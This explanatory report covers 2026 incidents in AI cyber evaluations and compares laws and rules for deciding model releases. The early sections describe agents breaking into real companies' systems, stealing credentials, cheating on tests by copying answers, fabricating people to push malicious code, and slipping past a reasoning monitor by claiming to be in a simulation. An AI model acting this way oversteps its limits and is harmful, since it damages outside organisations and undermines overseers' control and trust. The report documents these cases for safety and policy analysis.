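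OpenAI had also left off its monitors for the models' written reasoning during these tests. It didn't need to, because a monitor that only alerts staff doesn't lower a model's score, unlike a classifier that blocks hacking. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate may be generous, because OpenAI improved the monitor using lessons from the incident.

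The cheating could also make the test results inaccurate, because an agent that copies an answer from someone else's server may get credit for a task it couldn't solve. Breaking into the server is still evidence of a different and perhaps more worrying ability.

Three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report says otherwise. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, says that about 1,200 agents had used the message board. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. The investigation therefore provided independent evidence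 about how the agents behaved that week, but not about why staff had failed to stop them in May and June.

### One testing company and four developers

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports three incidents dating back to April. All three occurred in tests built by Irregular, the security company that also tested Astra for OpenAI. The models ran without the usual classifiers and monitoring, but unlike helpful-only versions, they still had their safety training. Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

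The consequences varied:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, and took credentials and several hundred rows of data.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used stolen credentials to get into a security company's infrastructure.
- An internal research model broke into one company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

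Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by then had noticed.

The incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 of those searched. Many of the other runs may have been properly sealed off, so the low rate doesn't show that the models rarely attack when they can reach real targets. Rare behaviour matters more in testing than in a single demonstration because developers repeat these exercises many thousands of times.

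Anthropic's first search had also missed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic (2026) disclosed it in September, then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July, it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had apparently believed that everything they attacked was part of the exercise. In September, it said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs. When researchers restarted Mythos 5 partway through its attack and gave it clearer signs that the systems were real, it usually continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model, which Anthropic had reported in July as stopping by itself, continued on most repeats. Isolation would have prevented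 all four incidents, but the models' reckless behaviour would still have needed fixing.

Less is known about the incidents at Meta and Google, including which safeguards were off. In early August, Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given a Meta model internet access and that the model had exploited a flaw in another company's service, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Unnamed sources cited in Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* said the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it changed the victim's internal systems. Willison notes that Google later confirmed that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, also during a test run by Irregular. Irregular's environments were also involved in a separate OpenAI incident reported on 4 August, which ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents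 expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* lists alongside the Anthropic and Meta cases.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces all the public disclosures to one problem in a single evaluation scenario, which the company says it had fixed before 30 July. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report, which says that each of its first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. The two companies may mean different things by "scenario". A full count would help, but The Record reports that Irregular gave none and used terms such as "several" and "a handful".

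Irregular also stressed that the Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI cases were not sandbox escapes, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). The distinction matters when judging the models' ability, because using an open connection takes little skill, but it makes no difference to the companies whose systems the models entered. Anthropic accepts that it too could have caught the problem by checking the connection beforehand or watching the tests as they ran.

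### A British test with the internet switched on

On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed an incident with a different cause. AISI had deliberately given models internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, as it usually did in this kind of test. Its *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July, in 10 of 122 runs.

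Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions that went beyond the exercise, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The difference is large, but the runs were not independent, because some agents found accounts and instructions that earlier agents had left online.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence of real harm, though it says only human vigilance prevented harm in several cases.

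The behaviour began three days before a security alert on 28 July, and the institute stopped every run within an hour of the alert. Nobody had set up live monitoring for the test, and the alert came from a general check on network traffic. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that the task had no legitimate solution. In others, the agent had everything it needed to solve the task as intended but still went beyond the task. The institute had not specifically told the models to leave real people alone because such instructions had not seemed necessary before.

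Anthropic had stopped its own cyber tests on 23 July, two days before the first of these actions, but did not publish its reasons until 30 July. If it had immediately warned everyone testing its models without safeguards, the institute might have checked its own internet settings in time. Developers can warn other testers right away and still reasonably wait to name victims.

The institute points out that the public can't buy the models in the configurations it tested. Anthropic's later experiments support this reassurance by showing that Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked the three incidents the company disclosed in July. But trusted partners use a version of Mythos 5 that also runs without cyber safeguards. The incidents are therefore a weak argument against releasing a well-guarded version to the public, but a much stronger one for setting conditions on how partners run the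 unguarded version.

### Danger before release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued in January 2025 that tests just before release come too late for some dangers. Testing before sale makes sense for cars or toys, which mainly endanger the customer, but a powerful AI model can harm outsiders while it is still inside the company. Thieves may steal it, employees may misuse it, or the model may pursue goals that nobody intended, even during training. A company can end the last two dangers if it stops using the model, but the weights remain worth stealing as long as they exist.

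METR still thinks developers need to test models before release. It wants them to test earlier, at least before a model is widely used inside the company, and to forecast what their next models will be able to do. It also recommends better security for model weights, monitoring of internal use and public disclosure of dangerous abilities.

The incidents of 2026 support METR's main point, because the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never going to be released. They also complicate its advice to test models earlier, because earlier tests still run without safeguards and the harm happened during testing. Testing earlier reduces the danger only if the developer has also isolated the model by then.

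Ordinary internal work can go wrong in the same way. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes another unreleased OpenAI model that was told to keep its test results private but got onto the internet and posted them publicly. OpenAI withdrew the model, improved its safeguards and returned it to internal use, but appears to have waited at least ten weeks before telling the public. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared such incidents to a new aircraft crashing onto bystanders during a test flight.

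Transformer raises two further worries about internal use. An employee with a helpful-only version could use it to organise a cyberattack. Models also write much of the code at AI companies and could quietly spoil the research used to check their successors.

### New conditions for tests

Anthropic paused external cyber tests of unreleased models for several weeks and internal ones more briefly. Reuters reported on 31 August that external testing had resumed. The same day, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) set out what it now asks of organisations that test such models with reduced cyber safeguards:

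- The test runs in a sealed environment with no internet access by default, and the tester checks this every time.
- Before the real test, the model tries to escape under close human supervision.
- The tester confirms that each task has a solution.
- Every prompt says which targets and actions are allowed.
- A live monitor watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends a run that goes out of bounds.

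Anthropic also wants testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet." This remains clear even if someone has left the connection open. In that case, "you do not have internet access" would be false and may lead the model to treat real systems as simulated. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the tester will first consider whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond its permitted scope.

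OpenAI now requires monitoring of the model's reasoning in all tests and reinforcement learning that involve tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI is also writing clearer rules on who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it. In June, staff received an alert and let the test continue, so these rules address that mistake more directly than a stronger sandbox would.

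In mid-September, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. NPR reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was interested in a similar arrangement. Embedded evaluators could see warning signs that an outsider with a few days' access would miss. But Accenture also promotes Anthropic's AI tools to companies, which gives it a business reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

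Anthropic has separately agreed to let METR investigate its incidents for eight weeks, with an option to extend. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information, and METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. These terms are considerably better than the six days and fixed dates that OpenAI allowed.

### How much access outside testers should have

Outside testers often have little time. SecureBio agreed to test Astra for five business days and received four, according to NPR. AEF-1, a voluntary standard, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. If testers find no dangerous capabilities in four days, that may only be because they ran out of time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

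Outsiders can also find what a developer has overlooked. Anthropic admits that its checks before release did not reveal that Mythos 5 could misbehave so seriously. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits government testers with materially improving the security of the company's systems. Wider access would bring in more specialists and make the findings less dependent on a few organisations that need the developers' goodwill. METR has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies.

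The risk of theft is one reason to limit access. Outside testers seldom need the weights, so giving them access to a model need not make the weights much easier to steal. Stolen access is a more realistic danger. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* mentions that unauthorised users had reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos model. Anthropic's rules keep access keys outside the test environment so the model can't take them. Developers could also guard against dishonest employees and outside thieves by giving each named tester access that expires with the test, and by requiring a second person to approve any use of a helpful-only version.

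Accidents are a weaker reason for excluding outsiders. OpenAI ran the Hugging Face test itself, so a ban on outside testers would not have prevented that accident. Irregular's problem did affect several developers, but partly because they had all hired the same company. A sealed environment protects the public from accidents whoever runs the test. If a test needs the internet, the tester could allow access to only the required sites, after approval from someone who isn't responsible for finishing the test on time.

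Live monitoring helps in such cases but can't replace isolation. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in its incidents. A different monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because it treated the model's claim to be in a simulation as true.

Developers can also use approval to control what testers find. A developer is entitled to insist on a sealed environment and to inspect it, but has a much weaker claim to choose the questions, limit the dates under investigation or edit the conclusions. Even monitoring can weaken a test, because a developer that reads every request learns the questions and could train its next model to pass. The tester or a third party could run the monitor instead and send the developer only the alerts. Small organisations may not be able to afford this or their own secure environment.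 CSIS recommends that Congress fund secure cyber ranges and access for independent evaluators.

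## What laws and government agreements require

Developers mostly decide how much access outside testers get, although EU rules now limit that freedom. In the United States, state laws mainly require developers to publish what they do about severe risks, and the federal government relies on voluntary agreements. None of these laws or agreements sets a fixed level of capability above which releasing a model is illegal.

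### What the EU Code requires of tests

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", a category meant for the most advanced models. The Act is binding, but the detailed instructions are in the safety and security chapter of a voluntary code, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). A company can follow the Code to show that it complies with the Act, though doing so is not conclusive proof. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

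The Code comes close to requiring developers to test every model without safeguards, though it doesn't say so outright. Testers must be as good at eliciting the model's capabilities as the people likely to misuse it, so if those people could remove its refusals, the testers need to do the same. Testers must also minimise the risk of sandbagging and have enough engineering support to find refusals that lower the scores. Where appropriate, they get the version with the fewest safeguards, "such as a helpful-only model version, if it exists". A developer that has never built a helpful-only model still needs some way to find out what an attacker could achieve.

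Before release, the developer must prepare a report for the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. The report compares the risks when safeguards are in place with the risks when the model's abilities are fully drawn out. It includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Ho and Berg complained that companies published too little for outsiders to judge their biological tests. Under the Code, regulators receive much of that information, but the public may not.

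Before release, qualified independent evaluators must test the model with adequate time and resources. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests, but SecureBio got four to test Astra. After release, the developer must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. The developer can choose these evaluators by published criteria and impose stricter security for the less guarded version. It may not train its models on their test requests without permission, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. OpenAI had much more control over METR's review of gpt-oss because it could approve what METR published.

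Outside testing before release has two exceptions. If a developer searches early and still can't find a qualified evaluator, it may continue without one but must allow for the added uncertainty. It can also skip outside tests for a particular risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that has already been through the process. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor differences.

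The second exception lets developers avoid repeating expensive tests on minor updates, but it relies on their own comparison. Low scores can also mislead, as one of Mythos 5's virology scores did. The Code calls for a wide safety margin for measurement errors, but this helps only if developers suspect such an error is possible.

### How the Code connects results to release

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires developers to define measurable tiers of model capability for the main risks, including biological weapons and cyberattacks. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. Developers must also explain how they will use the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a margin in case tests miss some of the model's capabilities or safeguards fail.

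Under the Code, a developer may continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and assess the model again, and if necessary restrict, withhold or recall it. A capability result can therefore block release, but only if the developer judges the remaining risk unacceptable. The Code gives no figure for acceptable risk, so two companies with identical results could reach different decisions and both comply.

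The safeguards must suit the way the developer plans to release the model, and they must withstand attempts to bypass them or remove them by retraining. For an open-weight model, refusals that a user can remove in minutes should count for very little. The Code suggests staged access as one safeguard, such as starting with vetted users or holding back the weights at first.

The Code also uses a test of marginal risk. A developer is exempt from the Code's rules on protecting a model from theft if the model is less capable than at least one that anyone can download. This exemption is sensible when the downloadable model is better at everything, but riskier when the new model is weaker overall yet better at one dangerous task. The Code doesn't specify how to compare the two models.

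The AI Office could begin enforcing these rules for new models in August 2026 and can do so for older ones from August 2027, according to Hill's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Articles 92 and 93 of the AI Act let the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, evaluate a model itself and ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. If the developer doesn't comply, the Commission can fine it under Article 101 up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer doesn't need the AI Office's approval before release, but it risks a fine or recall if it assesses its own model too leniently.

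### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, lists four main duties. Certain developers must publish a framework for managing severe risks, post a report before offering a new model to others, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. According to another law firm, Latham & Watkins, the reports on new models cover the models' abilities, the results of risk assessments, and evaluations by third parties. But the law doesn't require developers to get outside evaluations or to test models without safeguards. The state attorney general can seek penalties from companies that break the law.

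SB 53 also sets no standard for how good a company's precautions must be. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from an advocacy group, argues that a company could write that it does almost nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. A company could also drop a promise by publishing a new policy. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic removed its general commitment to pause, so this concern is realistic.

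GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) argues for this approach. Lawmakers risk entrenching rules that don't work if they act early, and leaving the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own precautions, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives the state ways to check it. That information could support stricter rules later.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that these developers must publish safety frameworks and reports on their models, and tell the state about critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new state office called DIGIT will oversee them. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. By comparison, the EU's maximum fine for a company with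 annual revenue of $20 billion would be $600 million.

The version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in 2025 was stricter. It required companies' safety protocols to be reasonable, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, and reportedly barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The Paypers lists neither requirement among the duties that begin in January. The reported ban would have depended on risk, so a developer could still have argued that good safeguards made a very capable model reasonable to release.

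New York has also set up a research centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced models and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. This could give the state evidence that doesn't come from developers. But the listed duties don't require developers to give the centre a version without safeguards, so it may have to test the version the public gets.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It imposes similar duties and adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's overview of the new requirements. These audits check compliance, so an auditor could confirm that a company ran every test it promised without finding out whether the tests were any good.

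Since passing SB 53, California has gone further. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law to certify independent organisations that review models and recommend ways to reduce risks, according to his *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). He also signed rules on the independence of AI auditors. These laws should make it easier to find qualified outside reviewers, but their recommendations don't stop a release.

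### What the federal government asks for

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 creates a capability threshold for AI models but gives the government no power to block the release of a model that crosses it. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), federal agencies develop classified tests of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides when a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Its developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before offering the model to other trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose those partners. The order rules out using these provisions to require a licence or approval for releases.

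The period in an earlier draft was 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Thirty days is about the same as the 20 business days that the EU Code suggests, if the developer grants the full period. The order doesn't specify whether government testers should get a version without safeguards. It also covers only hacking, so a model could be very dangerous in biology without becoming a covered frontier model.

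Secrecy makes the order harder to judge. The government has good reasons to classify the tests, since publishing them might reveal which systems it knows how to attack and could let developers train their models to pass. Hiding the procedure for reviewing models is harder to justify. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish the voluntary framework that the agencies had designed under the order.

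The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes the order as voluntary but with mandatory implications. This view gained support ten days after Trump signed the order, when the Commerce Department used older export powers to make Anthropic suspend Fable 5. The ban on licensing covers only the order's own provisions, so it left those powers intact. After the suspension, developers may not feel free to refuse a voluntary test.

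The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, already had voluntary agreements with major developers to evaluate models before release. These focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), so they cover more kinds of risk than the June order. After the suspension, Anthropic promised government testers technical staff, computing power and early access to both its models and its safeguards, so they can measure each. Anthropic made this promise on its own, and its competitors don't have to match it.

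On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight: technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and doesn't specify a common testing method or a government-appointed auditor.

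Under the accord, reprinted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the outside auditor assesses whether a company's controls and monitoring "are operating as intended". An auditor could do this without learning what the model can do if the controls fail. Companies should also monitor their models' abilities, but the accord doesn't specify which results should delay a release. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the message to companies as "police yourselves". This seems fair, although according to the accord it may make sense to turn its steps into law as the technology develops.

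| Instrument | Is a test without safeguards required? | Must outsiders get such a version? | Can a result restrict release? | Who can enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Code | In effect, if likely attackers could remove the safeguards | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, if the developer finds the risk unacceptable or the Commission intervenes | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | No | No | No | State attorney general |
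| New York RAISE Act | No | No | No | DIGIT, a state office |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | No, but outsiders audit compliance | No | State authorities |
| June executive order and CAISI agreements | Left to the government and the developer | Only if the developer agrees | No | Nobody |
| White House accord | No | No | Only if the company decides so | Nobody |

### Proposals for stronger powers

In November, California's government proposed going well beyond SB 53. The state would set baseline standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Licensed testers would have sufficient access to models and give regulators unredacted findings. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports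 that the state might assign testers to companies rather than let developers choose and hire their own. A METR employee had told a state hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies.

Under the proposal, California could also order an immediate shutdown if it had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* explains that the state would have to use the least restrictive effective measure, and that developers could challenge the order in court. A high score without safeguards would probably not be enough, because it doesn't show that harm is imminent. The testing standards are therefore more likely than the shutdown power to affect ordinary releases, but both would need new legislation.

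Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that would give the government a narrower power to block models. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the government could block a model only if there was a foreseeable risk that it would soon cause over $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could seek to block a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge to do so.

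Anthropic's bill would make a capability evaluation one part of the government's case. Officials would also have to show why so much risk remained despite safeguards and access limits. Outside evaluators would regularly review each developer and its models and report any imminent risk of this kind within 72 hours, which would give the department some independent evidence. Requiring the government to persuade a judge would protect developers from an unexplained order like the one that suspended Fable 5, but it could also slow the response to a real emergency. Anthropic has an interest in that protection. The bill would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

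Several bipartisan proposals in Congress would require evaluations before release or create ways to shut down dangerous systems, but none is law yet. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, which he thinks would be hard to get without weakening the bill.

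Courts may affect release decisions sooner. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI to hold it responsible for cyberattacks by its agents. If developers have to pay for such harm, they will have a financial reason to take worrying test results seriously, even where no law specifies how they must respond. Liability works poorly for the worst catastrophes, because the damage could exceed what a company could pay.

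### Arguments about a legal capability limit

A legal limit on model capabilities would take some release decisions away from developers. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) argue in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that private companies should not be the only ones to decide what is safe enough. Independent institutions check the safety of food and drugs because the companies that make them have an interest in selling them. Newman and colleagues want governments, academics and civil society to help set the thresholds for AI, with a margin for uncertainty. They also think safeguards are often too weak to be the only defence, so some models should not be released.

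A legal limit would also bind a careful company's competitors, at least those that sell in the same market, so the company could stop without falling behind them. The limit would not prevent someone abroad from publishing the weights of an equally capable model, but it could restrict the companies that host or sell that model.

The main objection to detailed rules is that the technology may change faster than the law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that compulsory transparency is a better starting point. Anthropic's experience supports this concern, because it has already had to revise its CB-2 threshold, and its manipulation test became too easy for its strongest models. A regulator could update its tests faster than a legislature could pass a new law, but it would still need results clear enough to defend in court, and Anthropic's verdict on CB-2 was not that clear.

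A limit based on ability alone would also leave out safeguards and the needs of defenders. If it had covered hacking at the level of Mythos 5 or Astra, it could have kept both models from security teams as well as criminals. Lawmakers could allow trusted access above the limit, or general release with strong enough safeguards, but they would then need a standard for judging those safeguards. Newman and colleagues' thresholds mark risks that would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", so even they don't propose a limit based on ability alone.

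A legal limit would also give developers more reason to want low scores. A developer could stay under the limit by using weak prompts, too few attempts or a version that still refuses, which would put an honest competitor that tested thoroughly at a disadvantage. Lawmakers would therefore have to require independent tests with safeguards off before a limit could work fairly. Those tests would also be useful without a limit. SB 53's defenders want to gather evidence before writing stricter rules, but the law doesn't require the tests that would best show where a limit should be.

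## Competing rules for deciding on release, with a worked example

A fixed capability limit is one of four rules that a government or company could use to decide on a release. Under a trigger rule, a developer whose model gets a dangerous test result must add safeguards named in advance, and may then release the model. A residual risk rule limits the harm expected despite safeguards. A marginal risk rule limits the harm the model would add to what existing models and tools allow. A model can pass one of these rules and fail another.

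### A fixed limit on capability

Under a fixed limit, a model that is too capable with its safeguards off cannot be released, however good the safeguards are. This rule's main attraction is that nobody has to judge the safeguards, which the developer has an interest in rating highly. Newman and colleagues come close to this rule when they write that plans for a model near an intolerable threshold "need to include saying no".

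Barnett and Thiergart (2024) go further in *Declare and Justify*. They want regulation to stop AI development, and certain releases, if tests show a high enough probability of danger, or if the developer can't justify the assumptions behind a reassuring result. For existing models, they list three such assumptions: testers have thought of every relevant way to cause harm, a model that fails the test task would also fail the real one, and the tests have drawn out the model's full ability. They think developers might be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people, but see no clear way to do so for a model acting by itself.

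The main objection to a fixed limit is that a model able to cause harm may not end up causing it. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, warn that thresholds can be too restrictive if they reflect only what a model could do, because attackers may not have access to the model or society may have improved its defences. Supporters of a fixed limit can reply that for the worst abilities one failure would be too many, and no developer can prove that its safeguards will never fail. This reply is persuasive for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, but much less so for one that finds flaws in ordinary software.

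A fixed limit also needs a clear measurement. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends thresholds specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold depended on a few experts' opinions of a model's originality and judgment, so it falls well short of that standard.

### A trigger for safeguards

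Most large developers, including members of the Frontier Model Forum, use a trigger rule. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, because test results are much less uncertain than estimates of risk. A developer that knows the thresholds in advance can also start building safeguards before it needs them.

Each company sets its own thresholds for adding safeguards or restricting release. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares two models from April 2026. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High for hacking, so it added safeguards and started a trusted-access programme. Claude Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, but Anthropic's main policy had no cyber threshold, so Anthropic restricted the model voluntarily.

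Anterola and colleagues propose a shared minimum to close this gap. Any model that completes the whole simulation at least once would need stronger safeguards, and both models would have met that threshold. Testers would fix the number of attempts in advance and allow 100 million tokens per attempt, because models get further with more computation.

A shared trigger would still not show that the safeguards it requires are good enough. One solution is to work backwards from harm. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes categories based on expected harm, each with responses set in advance. Koessler and colleagues similarly advise companies to decide how much risk is acceptable, then estimate which abilities would raise risk above that level and which safeguards would bring it back down. The trigger then serves as a practical substitute for a limit on residual risk.

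### A limit on residual risk

Other industries often limit risk directly. Koessler and colleagues report that in American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. When a risk falls between two such levels, many industries require operators to keep reducing it until the cost of further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

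A limit of this kind applies to harm itself, so it can set the same standard for both biology and hacking. It lets developers choose whichever safeguards work best, and a company that sets the limit before testing can't easily decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

Estimates of AI risk are unreliable because there have been few incidents to learn from, and a company can choose assumptions that produce the answer it wants. Koessler and colleagues accept that this is true for now, so they want risk estimates to inform decisions but not determine them. They suggest using outside assessors, or asking different people to estimate the risk at each stage of an attack, to make it harder for a company to get the answer it wants.

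A developer can set out its estimate in a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes between arguing that a model lacks a dangerous ability and arguing that its safeguards have withstood determined attacks. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through the second argument for an imaginary developer.

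The developer first pays people to extract answers to a set of harmful requests, and records how long they take to get past the safeguards. A separate team estimates how much time account bans would add. The developer then adds the total delay to the time an amateur attacker's project would take. If the project would take ten weeks with an unguarded model and the safeguards add another ten, only someone willing to spend twenty weeks gets as far. Experts estimate how many people try each year, how long they persist, and how likely they are to succeed with and without the model. The developer combines these figures to estimate how much harm the guarded model adds each year.

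The imaginary developer releases the model only if this figure is below its limit. It keeps testing the safeguards after release, and if the estimate rises towards the limit, it has a month to improve them or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues simulated what would happen if a bypass that defeats every safeguard suddenly appeared. With their example numbers, a month was fast enough, because attackers needed time to use the model's help and the risk took three months to exceed the limit.

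It would be too slow for an attack that takes only a few days or a few requests. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge this and call their calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". The calculation is more useful than a bare statement that the safeguards are sufficient, because critics can see which assumptions to dispute.

### A limit on marginal risk

A restriction that prevents no harm has drawbacks and no benefit. Kapoor and colleagues used this argument for open models, and large companies also apply it to closed ones. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, October 2025) found that at least six of thirteen published safety frameworks referred to risk relative to competitors' models: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

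According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), European transport regulation has a similar principle that a new system may introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. The AI version can be much weaker, because a developer may compare itself with a competitor that has poor safeguards. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

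The result depends heavily on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* compares two baselines, one with only the technology of about 2023 and one that includes the most dangerous models already available. It finds that developers are inconsistent about which they use. The second baseline rises with each release, as it did for open-weight models.

Comparing models is also difficult in practice. Williams and colleagues point out that a company would have to know whether a competitor's model is equally capable and less well protected, but competitors may keep their safeguards secret. Even a correct comparison can miss some of the added harm, because a second poorly guarded model may reach more users and attackers can combine two models with different strengths.

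In the discussion of the LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs*, one participant argues that there are only three to ten leading developers, so each one's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. Another disagrees, giving the example of three developers that each carry an independent 80% risk. If the risk is of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 96% with two developers and 99.2% with three. The third developer adds only about three percentage points, although disaster is almost certain either way.

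The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) proposes avoiding this problem by setting a stable limit on tolerable risk before measuring marginal risk against it. Developers would also need better evidence. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) supports marginal comparisons but finds that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools.

### Publishing results with and without safeguards

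Whichever rule a decision-maker prefers, Bowen and colleagues argue that developers should report test results both with and without safeguards. Each combination of results suggests a different response:

| | Model refuses dangerous requests | Model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous ability found** | Probably safe to offer online or as open weights | May be safe to release now, but a more capable successor will need better safeguards |
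| **Dangerous ability found** | May be safe online with restrictions; keep the weights secret | Improve safeguards before any release |

A developer needs both tests to place a model in the table, because the test without safeguards determines the row and the test with safeguards determines the column. If it ran only the test without safeguards, it could not tell whether a dangerous model was ready for restricted release. With only the other test, it might publish the weights of a model that was safe only because it refused harmful requests.

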